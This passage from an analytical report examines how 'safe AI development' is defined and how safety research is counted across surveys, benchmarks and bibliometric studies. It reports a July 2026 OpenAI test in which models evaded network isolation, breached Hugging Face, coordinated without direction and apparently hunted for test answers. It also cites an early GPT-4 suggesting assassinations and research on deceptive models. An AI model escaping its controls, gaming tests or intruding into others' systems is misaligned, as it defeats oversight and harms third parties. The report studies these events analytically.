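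Anthropic calls the campaign a "large-scale cyberattack". The phrase describes the number of targets and the amount of work the AI did, since the announcement mentions no deaths and gives no estimate of the cost. The harm Anthropic reported is far below the thresholds for casualties or property damage in California's SB 53. The relevant part of the law also requires that an attack happen without "meaningful human oversight", which is debatable here because people made several decisions in each operation. If a definition says only "large-scale", one reader could include the campaign because of its reach and another could exclude it because the reported damage was small.

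Developers also use "misuse" for things that have little to do with safety. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas, including biological misuse, surveillance, scams and illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs without permission. Distillation most directly harms the developer's business. A count of a company's misuse cases can therefore overstate the danger to the public unless it leaves such cases out.

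### The breach of Hugging Face

The categories of misuse and accident are harder to apply to an event in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls that should have isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

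Nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test, which makes the breach an accident by the pair's rule. But OpenAI had deliberately disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do, and had set them tasks that called for hacking. According to the same report, agents had used an internal software service in unexpected ways in May, and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. If staff understood these events as warnings at the time, Krueger would have a good case that the breach was a risk that people knew about and did not take seriously enough. If they did not, the breach was an accident even in his stricter sense.

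Shah and colleagues would ask whether the models knew that they were causing harm the developer did not intend. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets and may not have regarded this as cheating, which sounds like a mistake. But Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly enough to include harm that a model does not try to hide and harm that comes from a learned bias. By that standard, models that work their way past the controls around them are probably misaligned. OpenAI itself says that the actions were misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their paper, so whether it covers this breach depends on what the models "knew", which outsiders can only infer.

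In Bengio and colleagues' classification, the breach is a malfunction but not a loss of control, because OpenAI was able to stop the models. They wrote in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. The breach five months later does not refute this, but it involved a group of models acting for several days outside limits that OpenAI believed were in place.

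A system-safety investigator would ask why weak isolation, disabled safeguards, publicly exposed passwords and slow detection all occurred together, rather than choose among these answers. OpenAI's remedies suggest a similar diagnosis. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) lists stricter network limits, more isolated tests, stronger access controls and better monitoring, and the technical report adds changes to how OpenAI trains its models. The agents also coordinated without human direction, so part of the problem may belong to research on interacting agents rather than on single models.

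The damage was limited. The agents downloaded four private code repositories, and OpenAI said the breach did not affect its customers' data, as Avcioglu reports. According to The Record, Hugging Face initially found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but saw no sign of tampering with public models. This damage is also far below SB 53's threshold, although the law does cover models that evade their developer's control.

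The IAPS definition, however, is about the risks a system poses, and a breach that did little damage can still be evidence of a large risk. Hugging Face supplies models and data to many other organisations, so if the agents had altered its public files, they could have harmed people far beyond the company. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and said the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the breach is stronger evidence of danger from testing powerful models inside a company than of danger from the products it sells, and a definition limited to finished products would not cover that testing.

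## Deciding which research the definition includes

Anyone classifying the Hugging Face breach can read a long technical report about it, but someone surveying safety research must often decide whether to include each of several thousand papers from its title and abstract alone. The test they use to decide is called an inclusion rule. Two people who share a definition of safe AI development can still count different papers if they use different inclusion rules.

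### Aim, relevance and likely effect

A rule based on aim includes a paper if its authors were trying to prevent harm, as in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition. A rule based on relevance, like the one Delaney and colleagues applied, includes a paper if its results could help against the risk, whatever its authors intended. A rule based on likely effect includes a paper only if it will probably make AI safer on balance.

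Suppose a university team publishes a method for proving that tiny changes to a photograph cannot alter how a program labels it. The team wants more reliable image recognition and never mentions dangerous AI. A survey of work aimed at large-scale risks would exclude the paper. A survey of work relevant to those risks would include it if the same kind of proof might one day cover a more powerful system. A reader judging the paper's likely effect would have to estimate whether the method will ever work on large models and whether its main result will be better vision software.

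Aim is the quickest of these criteria to check because authors often state it in the abstract, but they can misdescribe it. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, an earlier IAPS paper on public support for alignment research, warn that people seeking money for capability work can present it as risk reduction. They think this is especially likely when large programmes have broad scopes or unclear definitions. Other researchers have a reason to leave out a safety aim, because talk of AI catastrophe would sound eccentric in their department. A rule based on aim also includes research that is sincerely meant to improve safety but increases risk.

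Judging research by its relevance to safety avoids these problems but includes too much, since almost any finding about how neural networks learn could help make them safer. Funders care most about the research's likely effect, but nobody can determine that from an abstract, and experts disagree about it. Guest and colleagues listed kinds of research that they thought would do much more to reduce risk than to make AI useful, and their reviewers sometimes disputed the examples.

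### A dispute over motivation

One bibliographic database covers research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. Its compilers wanted to help donors assess research organisations, and collected about 360 items that 17 organisations had produced between 2016 and 2020. They tried to select items by aim, including only those that were directly motivated by concern about transformative AI and added something substantial to the subject. They left out papers that would probably have been written without that concern. They conceded that judging motivation was subjective, but they had no time to collect everything relevant, which would have included every paper on adversarial examples, or inputs altered to fool a model.

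A machine-learning researcher objected that the database favoured organisations with a reputation for safety. It included AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, but omitted another robustness paper from the same year with the same first author and four times as many citations. The main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. The database also listed DeepMind's papers on verification (proving that a network will behave in a certain way) but omitted academic papers that some of them built on. The researcher suspected that people who try to judge motives end up relying on who the author's employer is.

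One of the compilers replied that consistency probably meant dropping most of those DeepMind papers as well. The compiler also explained that "motivated" was meant to pick out topics unusually likely to produce results about the safety of transformative AI, and had never referred to anyone's good intentions. That criterion is closer to relevance or likely effect than to aim, so the database's wording had probably misled its critics.

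The critic then imagined a small safety institute whose work on verification attracted little interest. Its papers would probably qualify, whereas papers by the academics who had drawn many others into the subject would not, although those academics had achieved more. The critic suggested including at least the early papers that started a productive line of research. The compiler liked the idea but could not recognise such papers without expert help, and the database was a side project.

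If the database excluded papers that somebody else would have written anyway, it would make a growing field appear to shrink, because any single paper on a safety problem becomes replaceable once enough researchers work on it. A rule based on relevance avoids this problem but needs another way to keep the number of papers manageable.

### How the IAPS survey found 80 papers

Delaney and colleagues kept the numbers down by covering only three companies. They read earlier research agendas, including those of Amodei and colleagues and of Critch and Krueger, consulted experts, and drew up 11 categories of research. A paper then had to meet three conditions:

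- Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI had published it on its website, or its first author listed one of them as an affiliation.
- It appeared between January 2022 and July 2024.
- It was relevant to safe AI development, judging by the title and abstract and, in doubtful cases, by the rest of the paper.

The researchers went through the companies' websites by hand. They also used a program to search the preprint server arXiv for papers from those companies with certain safety terms in the title, and checked the results themselves. When a paper fitted several categories, they chose the best fit, and they used a language model to check their choices.

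The last column of the table shows how the shares change without the papers on human feedback, which some readers may not regard as safety research.

| Category | What the research does | Papers | Share of 80 | Share of the other 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Improves the use of human judgements in training | 31 | 39% | – |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translates a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% | 39% |
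| Robustness | Improves behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | 20% |
| Safety evaluations | Tests for dangerous capabilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% | 18% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measures and reduces attempts to gain power | 3 | 4% | 6% |
| Honest AI | Makes systems report what they believe | 3 | 4% | 6% |
| Safety by design | Looks for safer alternatives to current methods | 2 | 3% | 4% |
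| Unlearning | Removes dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | 4% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Builds faulty models in order to study them | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Multi-agent safety | Studies risks from interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limits the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The rule concerns relevance, but the search made inclusion depend partly on the researchers' aims. A preprint missing from the companies' websites could enter the survey only if its title contained one of the chosen terms, and authors who think of their work as safety research are more likely to use those terms.

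### What "development" leaves out

Because the definition covers only development, it excludes technical governance, systemic safety and corrections to deployed systems. A deployment correction changes how a released system works, or whether people can use it, after new evidence of danger. Guest and colleagues want developers to remain able to make such corrections, because alignment research can create a false sense of security and a serious fault may show up only after release.

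The line between development and deployment is hard to apply to tests. A company can run the same dangerous-capability test during training, just before release and a year later, when new biological design software may have made the model more dangerous. Delaney and colleagues include the first two uses and exclude the third. A paper that introduces a test may not specify when to run it, so a surveyor will probably include it. Research on controlling untrusted AIs has a similar problem. It has its own category in the survey, but its main examples concern models already in use, at least inside the company that built them.

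Technical governance covers measures such as protecting a model from theft. A thief could strip out a model's safeguards and use it to plan an attack, so research on preventing theft reduces the kind of misuse that the IAPS definition mentions. This research doesn't change the model, though, so a survey of how companies build models can reasonably leave it out. Systemic safety is even further removed from the model, because better cyber defences protect a hospital from every attacker, including one who uses another company's model.

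Because of these exclusions, the total of 80 leaves out some of companies' work on large-scale risks. A company that spent heavily on guarding its models and monitoring its customers, but little on new training methods, would look inactive in the survey. A comparison of companies' whole effort against these risks would have to include the three excluded kinds of work.

### Personal data, stereotypes and hate speech

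Research on unlearning began partly as a response to privacy law, since the European Union's data protection rules give people a right to have their data erased. Researchers later tried to make models forget dangerous subjects. In one experiment described by Delaney and colleagues, researchers located a model's internal representations of dangerous concepts and disrupted them while preserving related harmless ones. The model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity fell almost to the level of random guessing, with little loss on ordinary tests. Delaney and colleagues include this kind of unlearning in their survey but exclude a Google DeepMind paper on removing personal data because they consider it probably less relevant to large-scale risks.

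The same distinction applies to safety evaluations. The definition includes tests of whether a model can help design a weapon or copy itself to another computer, but not tests for stereotypes, hate speech and leaks of private information, although Delaney and colleagues acknowledge a large body of research on them.

The survey looks inconsistent here because it includes training on human feedback, one of the main ways to stop chatbots producing hate speech. It also introduces robustness with the example of facial recognition that works less well for people of colour. A developer could therefore find that safe AI development includes the training that fixes offensive language but not the test that detects it.

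But the choices make sense if the question is whether a method would also work on a large-scale risk. Training a model to refuse racist requests can also teach it to refuse requests for a bomb, whereas a set of questions about stereotypes doesn't measure what a model knows about pathogens. Unlearning is harder to classify. Deleting one person's records may be a different task from deleting a subject discussed in thousands of documents, but a method that did both would belong in the survey. Surveyors who copy the IAPS rule should state the question about large-scale risk explicitly, because readers given only the word "relevant" will reach different answers.

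### Papers the survey missed

The first version of the survey left out some relevant preprints because of a fault in the code. Delaney and colleagues apologised and finalised a corrected version on 25 September 2024, but the original is still available, so anyone who quotes the counts should check which version they come from. The corrected version gives two figures for interpretability papers, 19 in the heading and 17 in the discussion. The categories add up to 80 only if the interpretability figure is 19.

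The search also missed relevant papers that fell outside its criteria. Delaney and colleagues regard DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation and other behaviour among several AI agents, as relevant to multi-agent safety, but the count included neither it nor similar papers. Some had a first author from outside the company, some were not linked on the company's website, and a title such as "Melting Pot 2.0" contains none of the search terms. The count of zero for multi-agent safety therefore does not mean that the companies had done no work on the subject.

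A specialist who checked the list thought it missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers from the period. The survey also counted Anthropic's short interpretability research updates because Anthropic's website listed them as papers, but omitted Google DeepMind blog posts that the specialist considered just as good. The survey team declined to add the missing papers because correcting the list for only one company would have made the comparison less fair. That decision was sound, but the survey probably still exaggerates Anthropic's lead in interpretability.

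Giving each paper a single label also hides some work. A paper that examines a model's internal workings to detect lies could count as interpretability or as honest AI, so the three papers labelled honest AI are not all of the companies' research on honesty. Companies also keep some results private. A defence against attacks may work better if attackers cannot read about it, and a discovery that improves a product may be worth hiding from competitors.

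The survey's broad pattern can hold despite errors of this size, because the 31 papers on human feedback far outnumber the one on model organisms of misalignment. Readers can conclude very little from differences of one or two papers among the small categories.

### Is training on human feedback safety research?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those rated highly. Researchers originally developed the method for safety, but it also turned language models into useful products because the models began to respond to what users asked for. Delaney and colleagues call this increase in usefulness the method's largest benefit and write that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research.

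If all 31 papers on human feedback were removed, interpretability would become the largest category of the companies' work, with 39% of the remaining 49 papers. But the human feedback papers differ in commercial value. Their category also covers debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge. Debate is meant for future systems whose work people can't easily check, and it has done little for existing products. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on the methods that pay off sooner.

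A funder looking for neglected research should therefore divide the category rather than delete it. The simplest solution for a survey is to publish totals with and without human feedback research and let readers choose between them.

### How safety research can speed up capabilities

Training on human feedback is an example of dual-use safety research, which makes AI systems both safer and more capable or useful. Capable systems pose their own risks, so Guest and colleagues want progress on safeguards to outpace progress on dangerous capabilities. They describe four ways alignment research could work against that goal.

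- A more useful system earns more money, which its developer can spend on training the next one. It can also help engineers with the work of building AI.
- A discovery made for safety may improve performance. One team that enabled models to handle longer texts wrote that it could not have done so without ideas from interpretability.
- Researchers may use safety funding for capability work.
- Warnings that AI could become extremely powerful may encourage people to build it. Concern about large-scale risks was part of the reason for founding Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

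Guest and colleagues doubt that accidental discoveries add much, since so many people are already trying to make AI more capable. They also doubt that warnings add much, because the power of AI attracts plenty of attention anyway. The commercial route looks more important, because it applies even when the safety research does exactly what its authors promised.

Successful alignment research can also leave people worse off. Suppose a model has a one in five chance of causing a disaster, so its developer keeps it in the laboratory. Researchers reduce the chance to one in a hundred, and the developer, who would bear only a small part of the damage, releases it. The model is safer, but the public now faces a danger it did not face while the model was in the laboratory. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley" and suggest licensing so that a regulator can block the release.

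They still think alignment research should be a priority. They advise governments and charities to support the projects that reduce large-scale risks most relative to how much the projects add to usefulness, because companies will pay for usefulness themselves. This is a ranking, so it doesn't rule out projects with a lower ratio. A funder with a small budget might support only research on power-seeking or deception, while one with a large budget would run out of such projects and move down the list.

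Applicants could be required to explain in detail how their project reduces risk, and critics could then look for flaws in the explanation. Guest and colleagues also consider sharing dual-use findings only with people who work on safeguards. They admit that secrecy would make the findings harder to check and build on, and that it will often be the wrong choice.

### The Safetywashing test of 2024

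These judgements depend heavily on opinion. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring the overlap between safety and capability instead. They use "safetywashing" for capability gains presented as progress on safety, and they argue that AI safety should mean research goals that experiments can separate from general capability.

They first took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and put them on a common scale. They then found the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varied most across the models. If *B* is the table of scores, with a row for each model, and PC₁ is the list of weights, the capabilities score of model *i* is (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ. This score captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' benchmark scores.

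Next they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means there is no consistent relationship, and −100% means one ranking reverses the other. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. A higher score on a safety benchmark always means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

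| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on overseeing advanced AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
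| Resisting human-written prompts that try to bypass safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Not repeating the answer the user wants | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP Biosecurity | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A definition that excluded those benchmarks would select very different research from the IAPS definition. It would exclude tests of human preference, which is the goal behind the largest category in the IAPS survey. It would include most of the bias tests, although bias is one of the main subjects that IAPS leaves out.

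Ren and colleagues also explain how research can get the safety label without deserving it. A company may use the label to look responsible, an applicant may use it to win a grant, and papers by well-known safety researchers often count as safety papers by default. The critic of the bibliographic database had complained about the last of these.

The test has serious limits as an inclusion rule. It assesses benchmarks, whereas survey writers and funders have to assess papers and projects. It also shows what tends to improve as models grow, not what prevents harm. Newer cars may be both faster and safer in a crash, but an engineer who designs a better airbag is still working on safety. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models will not solve on their own. That is good advice on priorities, but it doesn't show that work on other problems falls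 outside safety. They also accept that the list of safety problems will change as models do, so the same paper could pass in one year and fail in another.

A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as they point out. The strongly negative result for weapons was almost inevitable, because that benchmark consists of factual questions and rates models as safer the less they know.

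### Later tests of safety benchmarks

Even in 2024 the result could depend on how researchers calculated a score. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time on answers it gives with 70% confidence. Ren and colleagues tried two common measures of calibration on the same language questions. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while the other measure had only 20.1%. The Brier score adds a second quantity to the calibration error, the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of correct answers at a given level of confidence. This quantity approaches zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100%, so accurate models get a better score even if they are no better calibrated.

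Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found the same dependence in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides whether each was unsafe. They compared 20 models' results with their scores on a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 71% when they averaged performance on safe and unsafe records, but 16% when they counted only how many safe records the model correctly cleared. Another weakness of R-Judge's headline score is that a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.69, beating five of the 21 models with usable results.

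The study is small, and Wang and colleagues call it exploratory. One of its results also shows how small samples can mislead. With seven models, there was an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and a benchmark of willingness to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −64%, but with 18 models the correlation was 2%.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had already found a correlation of 76.8% between capability and scores on BBQ's unambiguous questions. This matters because accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result that companies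 report for a new model, according to Desai and colleagues. A surveyor who relies on a benchmark's name could therefore file a reasoning test under bias. But weak agreement between two benchmarks doesn't prove that either is bad, since they may measure different parts of a broad concept.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) concludes that capability and safety only partly improve together in AI agents, which use tools and act over several steps. Training for safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability more than general gains in capability would predict. This supports treating such training as separate safety research, even if it also helps sell the product.

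Whether a model becomes safer as it improves also depends on what "safer" means. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it could help design a weapon, which GPT-2 could not. GPT-5 could still be far better at refusing harmful requests. It would then score as safer than GPT-2 on a benchmark of refusals and less safe on a benchmark of dangerous knowledge, with both scores accurate.

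### Alignment in the wrong hands

Research that prevents accidents can also make misuse easier. Making a drone more reliable, for example, could help a terrorist. Guest and colleagues cite an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet harmless. When a tester posed as an opponent of AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI meant to release that version.

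*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the size of this trade-off as an empirical question and recommends that alignment papers briefly assess how malicious people might use the technique. It also proposes seeking methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine control over a system's behaviour. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, but it too opposes halting the research. It argues that faulty alignment has already contributed to suicides, and that mistakes will do more damage as systems act with less supervision.

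Under a rule based on likely effect, a surveyor would have to judge whether each paper would prevent enough accidents to outweigh any increase in misuse. Surveyors can rarely judge this from an abstract, so a more practical rule is to include papers relevant to accidents and mark those that could also increase misuse as dual-use. A funder has fewer projects to assess and can ask for an analysis of both effects.

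### Sorting projects under both definitions

The IAPS column in the table is based on whether research is relevant to large-scale risk during development, and the harm-based column is based on whether it aims to prevent or reduce harm. Where the same kind of research could have different aims, the answer in the harm-based column depends on what the researchers intend.

| Project | IAPS definition | Harm-based definition | Reason |
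|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles | In | In | It can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests as well as offensive ones |
| Finding concepts such as deception and bias inside a language model | In | In if the aim is to prevent harm | It might reveal dangerous goals, but researchers may only want to know how models work |
| Making a model forget how to build biological weapons | In | In | It reduces a large-scale misuse risk |
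| Making a model forget a person's data | Out | In | Loss of privacy is a harm, but usually not a large-scale one |
| Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks | In | In | The results inform decisions about training and release |
| Testing a model for stereotypes or hate speech | Out | In | The test reveals little about large-scale risks |
| Sleeper Agents, an experiment showing that deliberately deceptive models can stay deceptive after safety training | In | In | It tests whether safety methods would work on a dangerous model |
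| Melting Pot, DeepMind's tests of how AI agents behave together | In, but the survey's search missed it | Depends on the aim | It bears on failures of cooperation, but researchers may study cooperation for other reasons |
| Restricting a released model after a new danger appears | Out | In | The work happens after development |
| Protecting a model from theft | Out | In | IAPS classes it as technical governance |
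| Using AI to strengthen cyber defences | Out | In if the aim is to stop AI-enabled attacks | It changes the setting in which AI operates, and ordinary attacks are not harms from AI |

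## How much research each definition finds

Several of the projects just listed fall under only one of the two definitions, but measuring how much of the field depends on the choice requires counting papers. Delaney and colleagues applied the IAPS definition to only three companies, where they found 80 papers. Four larger surveys counted safety papers using their own definitions. Three of them report safety papers as a share of all the papers they examined, and the shares range from 3.1% to 12.5%. Much of that gap has causes other than the definitions.

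### Four surveys and their definitions

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used the widest definition in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They counted technical and policy research that identifies or reduces harm from AI, or that makes models safer or more reliable, before or after release. They set no minimum size of harm. Their definition is wider in one way than even Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, because a paper that makes a model more reliable can count even if preventing harm was not its purpose.

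The corpus was 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies or six American universities. A search for words such as "safety", "bias", "control" and "testing" roughly halved the set. A language model then rejected about two thirds of those, leaving 1,178.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) also counted harms of any size, but they read the papers themselves. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones, and kept 383. Each paper had to focus on AI, be motivated partly by the need for safe AI algorithms, and offer lessons beyond one narrow application. The last condition would probably exclude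 a study of a single employer's hiring chatbot, even if the chatbot did serious harm.

The other two surveys used a narrower definition, centred on highly capable systems. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, presents a tracker of three machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its compilers had a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 and put each into one of four classes:

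- AI safety, meaning work on frontier systems and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The model put 2,328 papers in the safety class.

Silva and Oduro used nearly the same four classes for their 69,290 papers. They chose a narrow definition of safety because it matches the risks that trigger action under companies' safety frameworks. Unlike the IAPS definition, theirs includes policy research, and it includes interpretability research even on toy models.

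The table also includes the study by Roytburg and Miller, who had to sort papers into safety and ethics before they could map co-authorship.

| Survey | Papers examined | What counted as safety | How they sorted the papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 on generative AI from 11 institutions, 2020 to March 2025 | Reducing harm or improving reliability, before or after release | Keywords, then a language model | 1,178 (12.5%) |
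| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 2,783 from a search for safety terms, to November 2023 | Work motivated by the need for safe AI, with lessons beyond one application | Human reading | 383 (share not comparable) |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 55,794 at three conferences, 2019–2026 | Frontier systems and misalignment | A language model | 2,328 (4.2%) |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems | A language model, in two stages | 2,182 (3.1%) |
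| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 at 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Broad, including robustness and explainability | Keywords, then a language model | 2,874, plus 609 mixed with ethics (3.4%) |

### Differences that come from period and corpus

The gap between 4.2% and 3.1% comes almost entirely from the years covered, rather than the definitions. The conference tracker includes 2026, the year with the highest share of safety papers, while Silva and Oduro stop at 2025. Without 2019 and 2026, the tracker's figure is 1,320 papers out of 41,114, or 3.2%. The two sources' yearly figures are also close.

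| Year | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 (0.3%) | not covered |
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 (8.3%) | not covered |

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the two surveys share three conferences, their classes have almost the same names, and both used models from the DeepSeek family. The agreement does show that two teams can apply this definition and get the same answer, but two teams could also do that with a poor definition.

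The rise from 0.3% to 8.3% starts from only nine papers, so a few more in 2019 would have made the multiple much smaller. The definition may also have produced some of the growth. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, research on attacks against a narrow image classifier belongs to reliability, while research on attacks against a language model belongs to safety. When researchers moved from image classifiers to chatbots, the same kind of work began to count as safety. A harm-based definition would count both if the aim was to prevent harm, and would probably show slower growth, though nobody has measured how much slower.

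The 12.5% that Strauss and colleagues found is harder to interpret because their definition and their corpus both raise the figure. Conference proceedings contain thousands of papers on subjects such as learning theory, where safety questions rarely arise. A corpus limited to generative AI excludes most of these papers, so safety would make up a larger share of it under any definition.

Their total also depends on how they credit joint work. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. This method reduces the count from 1,178 papers to 693. The data may also be incomplete. The paper that introduced OpenAI's method for training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations, seems to appear only as an earlier version with no citations.

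### How much a wider definition adds

The totals for ethics and reliability would show what the narrow definition leaves out, but the tracker's post doesn't give them. Silva and Oduro give one for ethics, 4,226 papers. Safety and ethics together come to 6,408 papers, or 9.2% of their corpus, almost three times the figure for safety alone. The 2,754 papers on fairness, discrimination, privacy and surveillance outnumber the whole safety class.

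The figure of 6,408 is only a rough estimate of how many papers fit Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition. It omits reliability papers, though some of that work, such as making a medical model less likely to misread a scan, may well be intended to prevent harm. It also includes some work that they would exclude. The ethics class contains 313 papers on normative and philosophical foundations, and some of these are probably about what fairness is rather than how to reduce unfairness.

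A wider definition can also reveal gaps that a narrow one misses. Delaney and colleagues excluded work on deployed systems, so their survey could not show whether companies neglect it. Strauss and colleagues included it and found little. Company research concentrated on alignment and on testing, mostly before release, while attention to bias had fallen so far that the topic, in their words, "now only receives attention from academic researchers".

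A further search covered all the generative AI papers, using words linked to eight areas of risk in deployment, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Weighted by authorship, 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%) matched. Companies had nine papers on medicine and eight on misinformation, while universities had 53 on each. No paper in the sample dealt with addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them.

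These counts are a better measure of what papers are about than of concern about risk. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers qualified as safety or reliability research, so many of the others may just describe a new use for a model. But a keyword search also misses papers that describe the same problem in different words. The contrast between companies and universities is more reliable than either percentage, since the same search produced both. It still covers only published research, so a company that monitors its users closely but publishes nothing about it would look negligent.

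### The search can decide the finding

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the 383 papers they reviewed into eight groups by the type of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning corrupted or unusual data. The second largest dealt with lack of monitoring, which covers privacy violations and models whose workings nobody understands. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as an agent tampering with its own reward, and included the few papers that treat existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues older traditions of engineering safety and that it is a mistake to equate it with existential risk.

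The papers do show that a lot of safety research has no connection with existential risk, but they are not a reliable guide to the proportions. One of the three search terms was "robust", the usual word for a method that copes with noisy data, so the search was almost bound to find a large group of papers on noise. The databases also leave out most preprints and all online forums, where researchers worried about extinction do much of their writing. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both omissions.

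In Silva and Oduro's survey, only 11.3% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts. In the other review, by contrast, the largest cluster of terms is about people, health, trust and accountability. Both results can be accurate, because classifying work on discrimination as ethics leaves less about people in the safety papers. Silva and Oduro knew this, and for their main question, about race, they added measures that don't depend on this classification. They found, for example, that three of the 254 papers that focused on race had abstracts describing racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

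### The 28 papers on catastrophic topics

Silva and Oduro describe 28 of their safety papers (1.3%) as research on catastrophic risk. Fourteen are on scheming and deception, 11 on testing for dangerous capabilities, two on control and one on biological risk.

The survey gave each paper only one main topic, so a paper that tests whether a chatbot will explain how to grow a pathogen would normally be counted under red-teaming. The survey didn't record how many abstracts mention catastrophe. The share that mention harm to people, 11.3%, can't be used instead, because the survey's instructions excluded mentions of catastrophic risk alone.

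The figure also changes with the list of topics. Scalable oversight, the supervision of systems that outperform their supervisors, has 113 papers. Agent foundations has 37, multi-agent safety 19, monitoring 18 and model organisms three. Many people who work on these five topics have very large risks in mind, and adding the topics to the 28 papers brings the total to 218, or 10%. The four topics that make up the 28 are also in the conference tracker, where they account for 101 of 2,328 papers, or 4.3%. Part of the difference between the two surveys' shares for these four topics must come from including 2026, and part from the surveys' different boundaries between topics.

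One of two possible explanations for such low numbers is that most of these researchers aren't thinking about catastrophe at all and study interpretability because it is interesting or useful. The tracker offers some support for this. In 2019, five of its nine safety papers were linked to an organisation or funder that it lists as concerned with safety, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The compilers think they missed about a tenth of such links, which is far too few to reverse the trend. But researchers outside those organisations can worry about catastrophe too.

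The other explanation is that general methods such as interpretability help against catastrophe whether or not a paper's abstract mentions it. To find out which explanation fits more papers, reviewers could read the introductions of 100 interpretability papers and record any motive given, then judge separately whether each method could work on a dangerous model.

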